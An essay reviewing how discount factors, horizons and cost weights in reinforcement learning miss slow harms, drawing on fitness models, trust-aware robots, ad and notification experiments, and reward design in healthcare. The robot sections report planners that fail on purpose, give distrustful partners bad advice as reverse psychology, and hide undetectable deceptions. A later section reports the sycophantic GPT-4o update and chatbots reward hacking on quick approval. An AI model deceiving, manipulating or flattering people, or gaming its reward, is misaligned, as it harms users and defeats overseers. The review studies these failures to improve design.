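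The benefit of sports training lasts longer than its harm, which reverses the usual problem. In the fitness-fatigue model, which Eric Banister and colleagues developed in the 1970s, each training session adds to both fitness and fatigue, and performance depends on the difference. Common settings are 42 days for fitness to fade and 7 days for fatigue, though the values that fit individual athletes vary widely. Suppose a session adds one unit of fitness and two of fatigue. Using these settings as recovery times, the undiscounted benefit is 42 and the harm is 14, so the session is well worth doing. An agent that acts once a day with a ten-day horizon counts 7.4 of the benefit and 7.9 of the harm, so it would cancel the session. It would recommend training only if its horizon exceeded about 11.5 days.

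For repeated prompts, the health-app models supply only fitted or assumed rates, such as the four days in HeartSteps.

### Robots that plan with trust as a state

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) presents the trust-POMDP, a model that lets a robot take a person's changing trust into account when it plans. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each level and updates these probabilities based on what the person does.

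The task was to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object. The team earned a reward of 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass if the robot moved it, and nothing if the person stepped in. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to trust ratings from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and reported their trust after each object. In the fitted model, trust after each object is a linear function of trust before it, much as in the harm model. The coefficients depend on which object the robot reached for and whether it succeeded, failed or was interrupted.

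The trust-POMDP robot moved the bottles first, because people let it handle those even when they trusted it little, and moved the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass when the robot took trust into account. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot, the reductions were 100 and 71 percent. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more reward in both experiments.

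Chen and colleagues call the robot that ignored trust "myopic", but it had the same discount factor as the robot that tracked trust. With gamma = 0.99 and five objects, even the last object kept 96 percent of its weight. The experiments therefore show the value of including trust in the state but give little evidence about how long the horizon should be. The robot that ignored trust expected people's behaviour to stay the same, so only discounting made one order better than another. The 1 percent discount per step probably explains why it started with the most valuable object.

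The same model produced a robot that lowered trust on purpose. Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten, set the penalty for dropping it at 9, and allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object. The best plan was to try the can first. If the person did not step in, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much and failed with the bottles on purpose, so that they would take the glass themselves. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored -1.36 on average, against -1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

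Maximising task performance alone can lower trust, but this finding comes from simulated runs of the fitted model. In the experiments with people, the robot never failed. The lower trust was also justified in the simulation, because the robot was bad at handling the glass. Later successes could restore trust in this model, but the task ended with the glass, so restoring trust afterwards had no value in the plan. If the same person had to work with the robot again the next day, the deliberate failures would have a downside that the five-step plan leaves out.

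*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) tested a related trade-off with people over ten rounds. The robot and its human supervisor had different maps, so the robot's most efficient route could look wrong to the supervisor. The robot could take that route or a less efficient one that the supervisor expected. Its policy was to take the expected route while trust was in the lower half of the scale and the most efficient one once trust rose above that. The study recruited 79 people and excluded those who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer.

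On a scale from 0 to 1, final trust averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot and 0.385 with a robot that always took its lowest-cost route. Trust in the second robot did not change significantly between the first and last rounds, so its behaviour seems mainly to have kept trust from growing, rather than reduced it. A robot that always took the expected route also gained trust, but its total cost averaged 3,170, against 156 for the trust-aware robot. Much of that gap comes from one task in which the designers set the cost of the expected route at 500 and that of the lowest-cost route at 19.

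Zahedi and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.001 to 1, and most produced the same policy. In their model, trust rises one level each time the robot takes an expected route, so it can recover from the lowest of four levels to the highest in three rounds. Even a robot that gives future rewards almost no weight has a reason to be careful when trust is low, because a suspicious supervisor is likely to stop an unexpected route at once, and the robot incurs a penalty for that interruption in the same round.

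### When low trust is useful to the robot

Low trust may be as useful to a robot as high trust if the robot can predict how a distrustful person will act. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. A person who distrusts the robot either relies on their own judgement or does the opposite of what it recommends. If the robot predicts the opposite, it can give a distrustful partner bad advice to bring about the action it was aiming for. The partner then sees that the advice was wrong and trusts the robot even less, which makes the tactic more reliable at the next site.

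Guo and colleagues' model keeps one total for good experiences and another for bad ones, and trust is the good total's share of the two combined. A correct recommendation adds 10 to the good total and a wrong one adds 20 to the bad total. With starting totals of 50 and 100, trust begins at 0.33. The following table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot with accurate sensors, where a mission score closer to zero is better:

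| Robot's plan | Score if the distrustful partner does the opposite | Score if the distrustful partner uses their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the opposite | -768 | -809 | 0.22 |
| Expects the opposite, with a trust bonus | -833 | -763 | 0.35 |
| Expects the partner's own judgement | -878 | -711 | 0.48 |

The manipulative robot does better than the honest one only if it is right about its partner. If the partner simply ignores advice they distrust, the manipulative robot does worse and also loses their trust. The study simulated both kinds of partner, so it doesn't show how often real people do the opposite of what a robot recommends.

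The robot planned with gamma = 0.9, which gives a horizon of ten sites, and trust could not normally recover in that time. An honest robot that knows the exact probability of a threat at each site is still right only about three quarters of the time, because at many sites that probability is close to 0.5. By the model's numbers, it would need about 20 sites on average to bring trust from 0.33 back to 0.5, and the mission has only 15.

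A longer horizon would not necessarily make the robot honest. Guo and colleagues found that, at neutral trust, the robot preferred to lower trust when it had more sites ahead, but not at the last site. This is because a failure changes trust twice as much as a success and so reaches a useful extreme sooner. MONA, which trains on immediate reward and an overseer's approval, would remove this long-term incentive to lower trust. But bad advice to someone who already distrusts the robot earns reward immediately, so the overseer would also have to disapprove of it.

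The trust bonus in the table is an extra reward for recommendations that prove correct. It starts at about 30 and shrinks to almost zero by the last site, where the robot still manipulates a distrustful partner. The designers had to choose its size without knowing how much it would reduce task performance.

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to limit that cost in advance. They use potential-based shaping. In a mission with a fixed number of sites, N, the potential of the final state does not cancel out, so this kind of shaping can change the best policy. Guo and colleagues make the potential proportional to the total of good experiences and scale it to offset the discounting. If the designer is willing to lose at most epsilon in discounted task reward, the bonus works out at

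epsilon / N

for each correct recommendation, whenever the robot makes it. The robot can earn at most epsilon in bonuses over the whole mission, so it never gains by giving up more task reward than that.

Trust is in effect discounted less than the task, because the bonus keeps its full value while gamma = 0.9 shrinks the task reward. By the eleventh site, a correct recommendation earns 2.9 times as much relative to the task reward as it did at the first. In the simulation, an allowed loss of 30 made the robot honest at some levels of trust where it would otherwise have manipulated its partner, and an allowed loss of 300 made it honest at most levels. The paper does not specify the number of sites or how much each success or failure changes trust, so readers cannot work out whether trust could recover within the ten-step horizon.

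Rewarding trust can also teach a robot to hide its manipulation. In *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023), a simulated person and a robot play the card game Cheat against an opponent. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises the person whether to challenge. A success raises trust by as much as a failure of the same kind lowers it, so trust can recover within a game, which lasts at most ten rounds. The paper does not state the discount factor.

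When Yu and colleagues rewarded only team performance, the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when the opponent was not. Adding a trust term that applied only when trust was low changed these counts to 192 and 1,468. If the opponent is honest and the partner does not challenge, the cards stay face down and the partner never learns that the advice was wrong. With the trust term, the robot largely gave up the deceptions its partner could discover, but it used the hidden ones, which a penalty for lost trust does not cover, three times as often.

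## Consumer products tuned on short-term response

Companies with large consumer products can measure slow effects far better than a laboratory can, because they can keep millions of users in the same experimental group for a year or more. They rarely do so. A typical A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product, lasts between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms.

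A company can miss a slow harm because it discounts the future too heavily, because it measures the reward before the harm arrives, or because it never measures the harm at all. Discounting is seldom the direct cause, because most deployed systems are bandits or use short episodes, so they have no gamma that could give weight to next month's outcomes. Their history shows the harm short-sighted choices can do, but not how much a different gamma would have helped.

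### Ads that people learn to ignore

A search engine can earn more today by showing more ads, but people who keep seeing poor ads gradually stop clicking on them. Researchers at Google call this *ads blindness*. They call the opposite change, which follows good ads, *ads sightedness*.

Ads blindness is hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test because extra ads also change the number of clicks immediately, usually by much more than blindness does. This immediate effect drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the site. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to correct for the drift with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

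Suppose the treatment is a heavier ad load. One group sees it for several months, and then that group and the comparison group see identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the users learned earlier.

This design gives no results until the treatment ends, so they added a second experiment. Each day, they randomly picked new browsers from a large pool that nearly always saw the normal ads, and gave them the heavier load for that day only. They could compare people who saw the same ads on the same day, some after months of exposure to the heavier load and others after almost none. The difference between the groups showed the learned effect as it developed.

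Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate each time. The harm state in the linear model follows the same kind of curve when an agent keeps repeating an action. According to internal slides from Google (2023), made public in a US court case, the learned effect usually takes weeks to show up. Most of the studies lasted about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues don't report how fast blindness fades once the ads improve, although the period with identical ads could in principle reveal it.

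These results led Google to cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. In 2011 Google had also changed the auction that decides which ads appear, to account for the long-term impact of showing each ad, so expected later harm counts against an ad before it is shown. The team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), traces users' ad blindness to the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they led to, so Google could estimate the later harm from measurements available immediately. A more recent auction model by researchers at Google and Yale, described by PPC Land, treats the user's click rate as a state that changes with the ads shown in each round.

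In this case, short tests measured the reward too early, counting the extra revenue from more ads before users had learned to ignore the ads.

### Later advertising experiments

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, reused Google's design with about a million members in each group that saw a fixed density of ads. They too found that members who saw more ads became less likely to click on them. This learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, but most long-term effects were still growing after three months. Daily users adapted quickly, while people who had not visited for a month took longer. Learning may therefore depend more on visits than on days, in which case a single recovery time in days would be wrong for many users.

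The clearest measurement of a slow effect comes from the music service Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different ad loads from June 2014 to April 2016. The group with the most ads heard 84 percent more per hour than the group with the fewest. A 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent at first and by 0.07 percent by the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to mostly stabilise, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three.

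If the effect approached its final level exponentially, as ads blindness did at Google, this timing implies a time constant of roughly four to five months. In the linear harm model, a harm builds up and fades at the same rate, so the recovery time would also be four to five months. An agent that decides daily would then count these shares of the harm:

| Gamma | Horizon | Counted share |
|---|---|---|
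| 0.9 | 10 days | 6–7% |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 40–45% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 87–89% |

Real recovery could be slower than this. About 40 percent of the lost listening came from people who did not use Pandora in the final month, and they may not return when ads become less frequent. Goli and colleagues never returned the groups to a common ad load, so they did not test this.

Even the full long-run effect may not change the company's decision. By these figures, playing 10 percent more ads per hour reduces listening by 0.7 percent, so Pandora would still play about 9 percent more ads in total. Heavier ad loads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. A month-long test would have greatly understated how much listeners dislike ads, but Pandora might still have chosen the more profitable option based on it.

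*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. A test long enough to measure one effect of a product change may therefore be too short to measure another.

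*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment with over five million users of an Android app store. Showing six ads per search instead of one raised revenue per user by 43 percent but reduced app installs by up to 5 percent and daily engagement by up to 2.2 percent. Among people who saw at least four ads per search, engagement was still trending downwards.

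They then deployed a bandit that chooses the number of ads for each search term using recent revenue and installs. Over 22 days, it earned about as much as always showing five ads, with about 3 percent more installs. But its reward leaves out the harm to engagement that the experiment measured. If heavy ad loads gradually drive people away, the reward won't favor showing fewer ads until installs or revenue per search also fall. The company could still detect the harm, because 10 percent of users remain on fixed ad loads for comparison.

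### Sending fewer notifications

Notifications are even closer to the walking assistant's problem. *Should I send this notification?* (2022), on work at Twitter, says that a myopic system will always send a notification because any negative consequences come later. Such a system in effect uses gamma = 0, so of all these products it comes closest to having a fault in the discount factor itself. The Twitter team instead used reinforcement learning to estimate the value of sending or staying silent over several days, and tested it in production.

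Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which some users received only the more relevant notifications. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues do not give the size of either change. A two-week test would have favoured sending more notifications, again because it would have measured the reward too early.

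Similar reversals have occurred when platforms changed how they rank content. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe two of them, which the table compares with the Facebook experiment and one from Pinterest that did not reverse:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only more relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
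| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality checks from its ranking | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity down after two years |
| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users still up, by 2.5%, in a test of over a year |

The Pinterest result seems to be the more typical kind. The specialists at the workshop largely agreed that effects often change in size but rarely in sign, and that published work overstates how common reversals are because they are more interesting. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite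 direction.

These figures are reassuring about effects that develop within two months, but are weak evidence about slower ones. If an effect builds up as slowly as the one at Pandora, only about a third of it is visible after two months. Companies also tend to stop experiments with obviously bad results early, so the long experiments are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

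They also report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, about 15 percent of it has appeared after seven days and about half after four weeks. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system designed for long-term engagement, which rewards recommendations for the engagement that follows them. The online experiments lasted three to four weeks, so they may have ended when the system's effect on daily users was only about half complete.

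Some companies measure the effects of notifications weeks or months later. According to Eugene Yan's review *Push Notifications*, Pinterest randomly assigned users a weekly limit on notifications and recorded who unsubscribed. It then trained a model to predict how active those people would be in the fifth week after unsubscribing. To choose each user's limit, the system weighs the activity that more notifications bring against the risk that the user will unsubscribe and become less active. This reduced the number of notifications by 6 to 24 percent and raised site engagement by 1 to 3 percent. Twitter used outcomes from two months later for a similar purpose, reasoning that people may respond to frequent notifications at first and then become desensitised.

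Both systems can choose well without planning many steps ahead because the reward already includes the delayed result. But the delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Four weeks may be long enough to see what people do after they unsubscribe, but too short to detect irritation that builds up over a year among people who stay subscribed.

Duolingo, the language-learning app, handles repetition in its notifications in a way that resembles the harm state. It penalizes each notification template after use, and the penalty fades with a fixed half-life. This raised the number of daily users by 0.5 percent and the retention of new users by 2 percent. The penalty encourages variety, but it applies to each template separately, so it does not track how tired someone is of notifications in general.

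Sending fewer notifications does not always reduce engagement. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram stopped choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them and began choosing those that would most affect what people did. It sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline. Many of the earlier notifications may have gone to people who would have opened the app anyway.

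Nearly all of these experiments measure harm by its effect on usage or revenue, so, like HeartSteps and Oralytics, they miss unhappiness that doesn't change what people do. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. They caution that this does not show platforms have no effect on well-being.

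### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were skewed towards pleasing users. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

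The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), complicates this explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and small A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

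A higher discount factor would not have solved the problem. As OpenAI describes the training, the model responds to a prompt and receives a reward based on that response. The reward does not include the user's later decisions or feelings, so there are no later rewards to discount. A rating given right after a reply comes too early to reflect whether the advice turns out badly. But much of the failure came from not measuring the harm, because a test for sycophancy could have detected the problem before anyone suffered the consequences.

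The episode also reveals little about how quickly such harm builds up or heals. OpenAI saw within two days of the full release that the model's behaviour was wrong, and it published no measurements of users' trust or well-being in the following weeks. Its account is good evidence that quick approval can mislead developers, but it does not show that OpenAI observed a slow decline.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test of training on quick approval. Researchers trained two versions of a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions and compared them with the original, using at least a million prompts for each. The version that gave these reactions moderate weight received 9.7 percent more of them than the original, and the version that gave them heavy weight received 28 percent more. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. The heavily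 weighted version also showed reward hacking, earning reward in ways its designers had not intended. The test counted the same quick reactions that the training rewarded, so it could not show whether the advice served people well later.

### Feedback after the outcome

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people usually judge a response as soon as they have read it. A shopping assistant can earn a good rating by telling a customer that a television has a certain feature, even if the customer discovers at home that it does not. Counting future ratings more heavily would not help if no one rates the response after the television arrives.

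*RLHS* (2025) addresses this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a response. The paper tests the method on three tasks in which a model acts as a consultant. In simulations and experiments with people, the method left users significantly better off than training on immediate feedback did, while their satisfaction remained high. It corrects a reward measured too early by including the later result in the rating of the original response, without changing the discount factor.

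A simulation can only account for the consequences it includes. It is easy to simulate whether a product has a promised feature, but much harder to simulate a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over several months. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term effects, and suggest simulations that adapt as the interaction unfolds.

Using people's real outcomes would avoid errors in the simulation, but could bring back the incentive to manipulate people that MONA is designed to remove. A model rewarded for users' satisfaction a month later can raise its reward by giving good advice or by making users dependent on it. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight has the same weakness if the model can influence the measure of satisfaction.

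## Setting the discount factor, horizon and cost weights

Developers have no standard method for choosing a discount factor (gamma). In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says there are "no best practices" yet for designing rewards that match what people want, but he gives some working advice. He distinguishes the gamma used to score policies, which is part of the problem definition, from the gamma an algorithm uses while learning. He also suggests calculating how long a reward takes to fall to 10 percent of its value. For a self-driving car that acts every 100 milliseconds, this takes 23 seconds at gamma = 0.99, so an event a minute away has almost no influence.

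Medical studies tend to choose gamma case by case, and the three described here give reasons that have little to do with how long a harm takes to heal. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses 0.67, a horizon of three hours, because glucose levels can change quickly. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* uses 0.99 so that late deaths count nearly as much as early ones. But with a decision every two hours, a death a day later keeps 89 percent of its weight and a death a week later only 43 percent. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the treatment of high blood pressure, takes 0.97 from an earlier study to reflect a preference for earlier health benefits.

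Pulick and colleagues call the discount factor "ultimately a clinical decision". *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) similarly asks clinicians to judge whether short-term goals, such as keeping vital signs in range, will lead to good long-term outcomes.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) offers app designers something closer to a template. The app it describes reminds people with high blood pressure about salt when they arrive at a restaurant or grocery store. The team set three time-scales: a 30-minute window for the reward, two to four decisions a week, and an update to the algorithm every two months, which they thought was long enough for habituation to appear. They did not set one for recovery, and the algorithm is a bandit, so it gives no weight to later effects.

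### From a recovery time to a horizon

Suppose the annoyance from the walking assistant's prompts has a recovery time of 60 days instead of 20. With a cost weight of 1/30, each prompt causes a total harm of 60 / 30 = 2, still twice its benefit of 1.

A cost weight is easier to judge when it is stated as a trade. At a weight of 1/30, one extra walk makes up for 30 days at one unit of annoyance, and the designer can ask users whether that seems right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) applies a similar test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. For each one, it calculates how many kilometres per collision a car must average for driving to score the same as staying parked. By the paper's rough estimates, a car that crashed as often as a drunk American teenager would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked under all nine.

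The designer then chooses s, the share of the harm that the agent should count. Solving the counted-share formula for the horizon gives

H = 1 + s · T / (1 - s).

For a recovery time of 60 days, the choices look like this:

| Share counted | Horizon in days | Daily gamma | Most the agent can lose on one wrong prompt | Long-run payoff if cost grows with the square of annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
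| 24% | 20 | 0.95 | 76% of its harm | -9 times the best |
| 50% | 61 | 0.984 | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 241 | 0.996 | 20% | 94% of the best |
| 90% | 541 | 0.998 | 10% | 99% |
| 95% | 1,141 | 0.999 | 5% | 99.7% |

The loss on a wrong prompt can't exceed the uncounted part of the harm, because the benefit is at least as large as the counted part. The walking assistant would choose correctly at any horizon above 61 days, but a designer who is unsure of the harm needs more margin. Counting 90 percent of the harm seems a sensible target, since counting 95 percent doubles the horizon and gains almost nothing.

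Knox's 10 percent rule shows that the shortest horizon in the table is too short. At gamma = 0.95, a cost 45 days away gets 10 percent of its full weight, but 47 percent of the annoyance from a prompt remains after that time.

### Whether an app could learn with a 541-day horizon

A new app probably could not. HeartSteps V2 was designed to run for about three months per user, and even the ADAPT trial lasts only nine months. Knox has not seen a deep reinforcement learning paper whose algorithm used a gamma above 0.999, and most use 0.99 or less.

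The earlier comparison of pairs of users shows roughly how much data is needed. Suppose again that the noise in each daily difference has a standard deviation of 5 units and stays constant for each pair. The developer wants to estimate a prompt's total annoyance, 60 unit-days, with a standard error of 6. At the 541-day horizon, this takes about 200,000 pairs, followed for years. At gamma = 0.95, it takes about 4,300 pairs if the estimate is scaled up to include the share of annoyance that discounting leaves out. If the noise is instead independent from day to day, the developer needs only about 190 and 110 pairs, respectively, so lasting differences between users account for most of the pairs needed.

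Theory also suggests that long horizons make learning harder. Pulick and colleagues prove an upper bound on their algorithm's total regret that grows with the cube of the horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 20 days to 541 multiplies this bound by about 20,000, although they think a tighter bound may be possible.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinical trial teams often have to fix every setting in advance, because changing one midway can invalidate the results. Between trials, a team could still lengthen the horizon as data accumulate.

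Training in a simulator avoids the shortage of data, since the simulator can run decades of prompts for each simulated user. But the agent will learn whatever recovery time the designer built into the simulator.

### Raising the cost weight instead

If the horizon has to stay at 20 days, the designer can raise the cost weight. At gamma = 0.95, the assistant counts only 24 percent of the annoyance, so it values a prompt's harm at 0.48 instead of 2 and sends a prompt every morning. Multiplying the cost weight by 1 / 0.24, or about 4.2, raises the counted harm to 2, and the assistant sends no prompts. The same multiplier gives the right steady level of annoyance when the cost grows with the square of the annoyance.

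An up-front penalty of 2 also works, as does adding an accurate estimate of long-run value to the reward. A limit on discounted annoyance does not remove the need for a correction.

One multiplier is enough only if everything it multiplies heals at the same speed. Suppose an app records itching and skin damage as a single discomfort score. If the skin damage in the earlier scratching example has a recovery time of 60 steps instead of 100, total relief is still 2 and total damage is 3, so scratching is a bad choice.

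At gamma = 0.95, the discounted relief is 1.81 and the discounted damage is 0.72, so the agent scratches. A weight of 4.2 on the whole score raises these to 7.6 and 3.0, and the agent still scratches. Any positive weight would give the same result because it scales relief and damage equally.

Separate weights solve this. Multiplying the itch by 1.1 and the damage by 4.2 restores their true totals of 2 and 3, but the app must then measure them separately. If the app has only the combined score, the designer can leave that score unchanged and add an immediate penalty of 2.28 for the missing damage.

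A single multiplier can't correct the costs of both fast and slow harms, even when no relief is involved. Suppose irritation from a loud prompt has a recovery time of two days, and irritation from a nagging prompt has a recovery time of 60 days. A multiplier of 4.2 corrects the cost of the nagging prompt but makes the loud prompt look 3.8 times as bad as it is.

For some harms, no cost weight is appropriate. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) argues that designers should not represent hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because an optimiser can accept a penalty in exchange for enough reward elsewhere. Discounting makes this easier by shrinking delayed penalties. At a daily gamma of 0.95, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives in 200 days counts as 0.035. Knox warns about algorithms that clip rewards to a fixed range, which can also cut a large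 penalty to almost nothing.

### When the recovery time is wrong

All of these corrections depend on T, but not equally. Suppose the designer believes that T is 20 days when it is really 60, or the reverse. The agent then counts these shares of the true harm:

| Method | Believed 20, really 60 | Believed 60, really 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon chosen to count 90% | 75% | 96% |
| gamma = 0.95 with a corrected cost weight | 49% | 203% |
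| Up-front charge | 33% | 300% |

The long horizon tolerates the designer's errors best because the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the annoyance lasts, whereas an up-front penalty depends entirely on the designer's estimate of the annoyance.

If T is really 60, each prompt does a harm of 2, against a benefit of 1. An agent that counts 75 percent of the harm puts it at 1.5 and does not prompt. With the corrected weight, the agent puts the harm at 0.99, just under the benefit, so it prompts every day, at a net loss of 1 per prompt. The up-front charge leads to the same mistake.

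If T is really 20, a prompt causes only 0.67 of harm and is worth sending. The long-horizon agent sends it, but the other two don't and give up 0.33 a day, a third of the loss from the opposite error.

Overestimating T also loses less payoff than underestimating it when the cost grows with the square of annoyance. With the corrected weight, the underestimate leads to about twice the best level of annoyance and a long-run payoff slightly below zero. The overestimate leads to about half the best level and keeps 74 percent of the best payoff.

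This asymmetry is a reason to choose a T on the high side for walking prompts. Withholding a prompt loses at most its benefit, whereas the harm from sending one keeps growing with T. For a reminder to take heart medication, the missed benefit could be much larger, so the designer might reasonably choose a T on the low side.

A designer who thinks T is equally likely to be 20 or 60 days should base the penalty on the mean, 40 days, because total harm is proportional to T. The expected harm of a prompt is then 1.33, which is still enough to keep the assistant silent.

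Measuring T from one person is even harder when T is 60 days than in the earlier 20-day example. With the same 90 perfect daily readings, the range within one standard error extends from 28 days to infinity, where the annoyance never fades. Combining data from 100 people narrows the range to 54–68 days, but only if they all recover at the same speed.

### People who recover at different speeds

Suppose half of the users have a recovery time of 20 days and the other half 100, so the average is still 60. Thirty days after a prompt, the first group has 21 percent of its annoyance left and the second has 74 percent. A developer who fits a single recovery rate to the average of those percentages would estimate a recovery time of 41 days. Early measurements mostly capture the faster group's recovery, so a short study will tend to underestimate the average recovery time.

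No single penalty suits both fast and slow healers. If the penalty covers 60 days of harm for everyone, the assistant sends no prompts, and fast healers miss prompts that would have been worth 0.33 each. If it covers 20 days, the assistant prompts every day, and slow healers lose 2.33 per prompt. It seems better to start everyone at 60 days and shorten the period for people whose own data show quick recovery. The assistant would need to send a few random prompts to collect those data.

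Gazi and colleagues describe partial pooling as a way to combine a person's own data with everyone else's and balance the two. An app could apply it to recovery times. In *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) try to avoid training a separate policy for each weight. Their method learns from networks trained at a few settings and approximates the outputs at settings in between. One intended use is a cancer treatment policy that balances tumour shrinkage against immune damage, where the right balance differs between patients.

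### Checks before launch

A designer should train the agent at several values of gamma and see whether its policy changes. The values should include intermediate ones, since the hazard fork from Samiei and colleagues has the same best choice at both extremes and a different one in the middle. Doubling the horizon from 10 days to 1,280 takes only eight runs. The designer could use Amad and van der Schaar's approximation to choose which values to test between those, but it might smooth over an abrupt change.

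The sweep is more informative if the designer recalculates the corrected weight at each gamma. If the assumed recovery time is right, the assistant's policy should then be the same at every gamma. If the designer assumes 20 days and the true time is 60, the assistant prompts daily at horizons below 21 days and stays silent above that. Such a change suggests that some part of the harm heals more slowly than the designer assumed.

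*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) suggests that a robust algorithm should learn broadly similar policies from short-term and long-term rewards. But if a slow harm is uncorrected, the policies should differ, so a difference between them may be the fault of the reward rather than the algorithm. Zhao likewise attributes the problem to the reward specification when small changes in a reward's definition produce very different policies.

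A sweep in a simulator that contains the wrong recovery time will find nothing wrong. The designer therefore also needs to score each policy on undiscounted harm under several recovery times. Suppose a prompt is worth 2.5 on the best day of the week and 0.75 on each of the other six, which averages 1 as before. The net result per week is then:

| Policy | T = 20 days | T = 60 days | T = 120 days |
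|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt every day | 2.3 | -7 | -21 |
| Prompt on the best day only | 1.8 | 0.5 | -1.5 |
| Never prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One prompt a week gives up only 0.5 if annoyance fades quickly and avoids most of the loss if it fades slowly, so a designer who can't determine T might well choose it. The scores include annoyance that lasts beyond the week, so a simulation must keep running after the last prompt to reproduce them.

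Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, separate training from scoring in this way, with gamma = 0.99 for learning and 1 for evaluation. But they report the same 0.99 for steps of one, two, four and eight hours. A survival reward 80 hours away keeps 45 percent of its weight with hourly steps and 90 percent with eight-hour steps, so the comparison between step lengths is partly a comparison between horizons.

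These checks are still needed even if the cost weight has been tuned until the agent behaves well in one simulator. Knox reports that 92 percent of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In a test where an agent had to find food and water, 53 percent of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policies did badly when the food and water were 15 steps apart.

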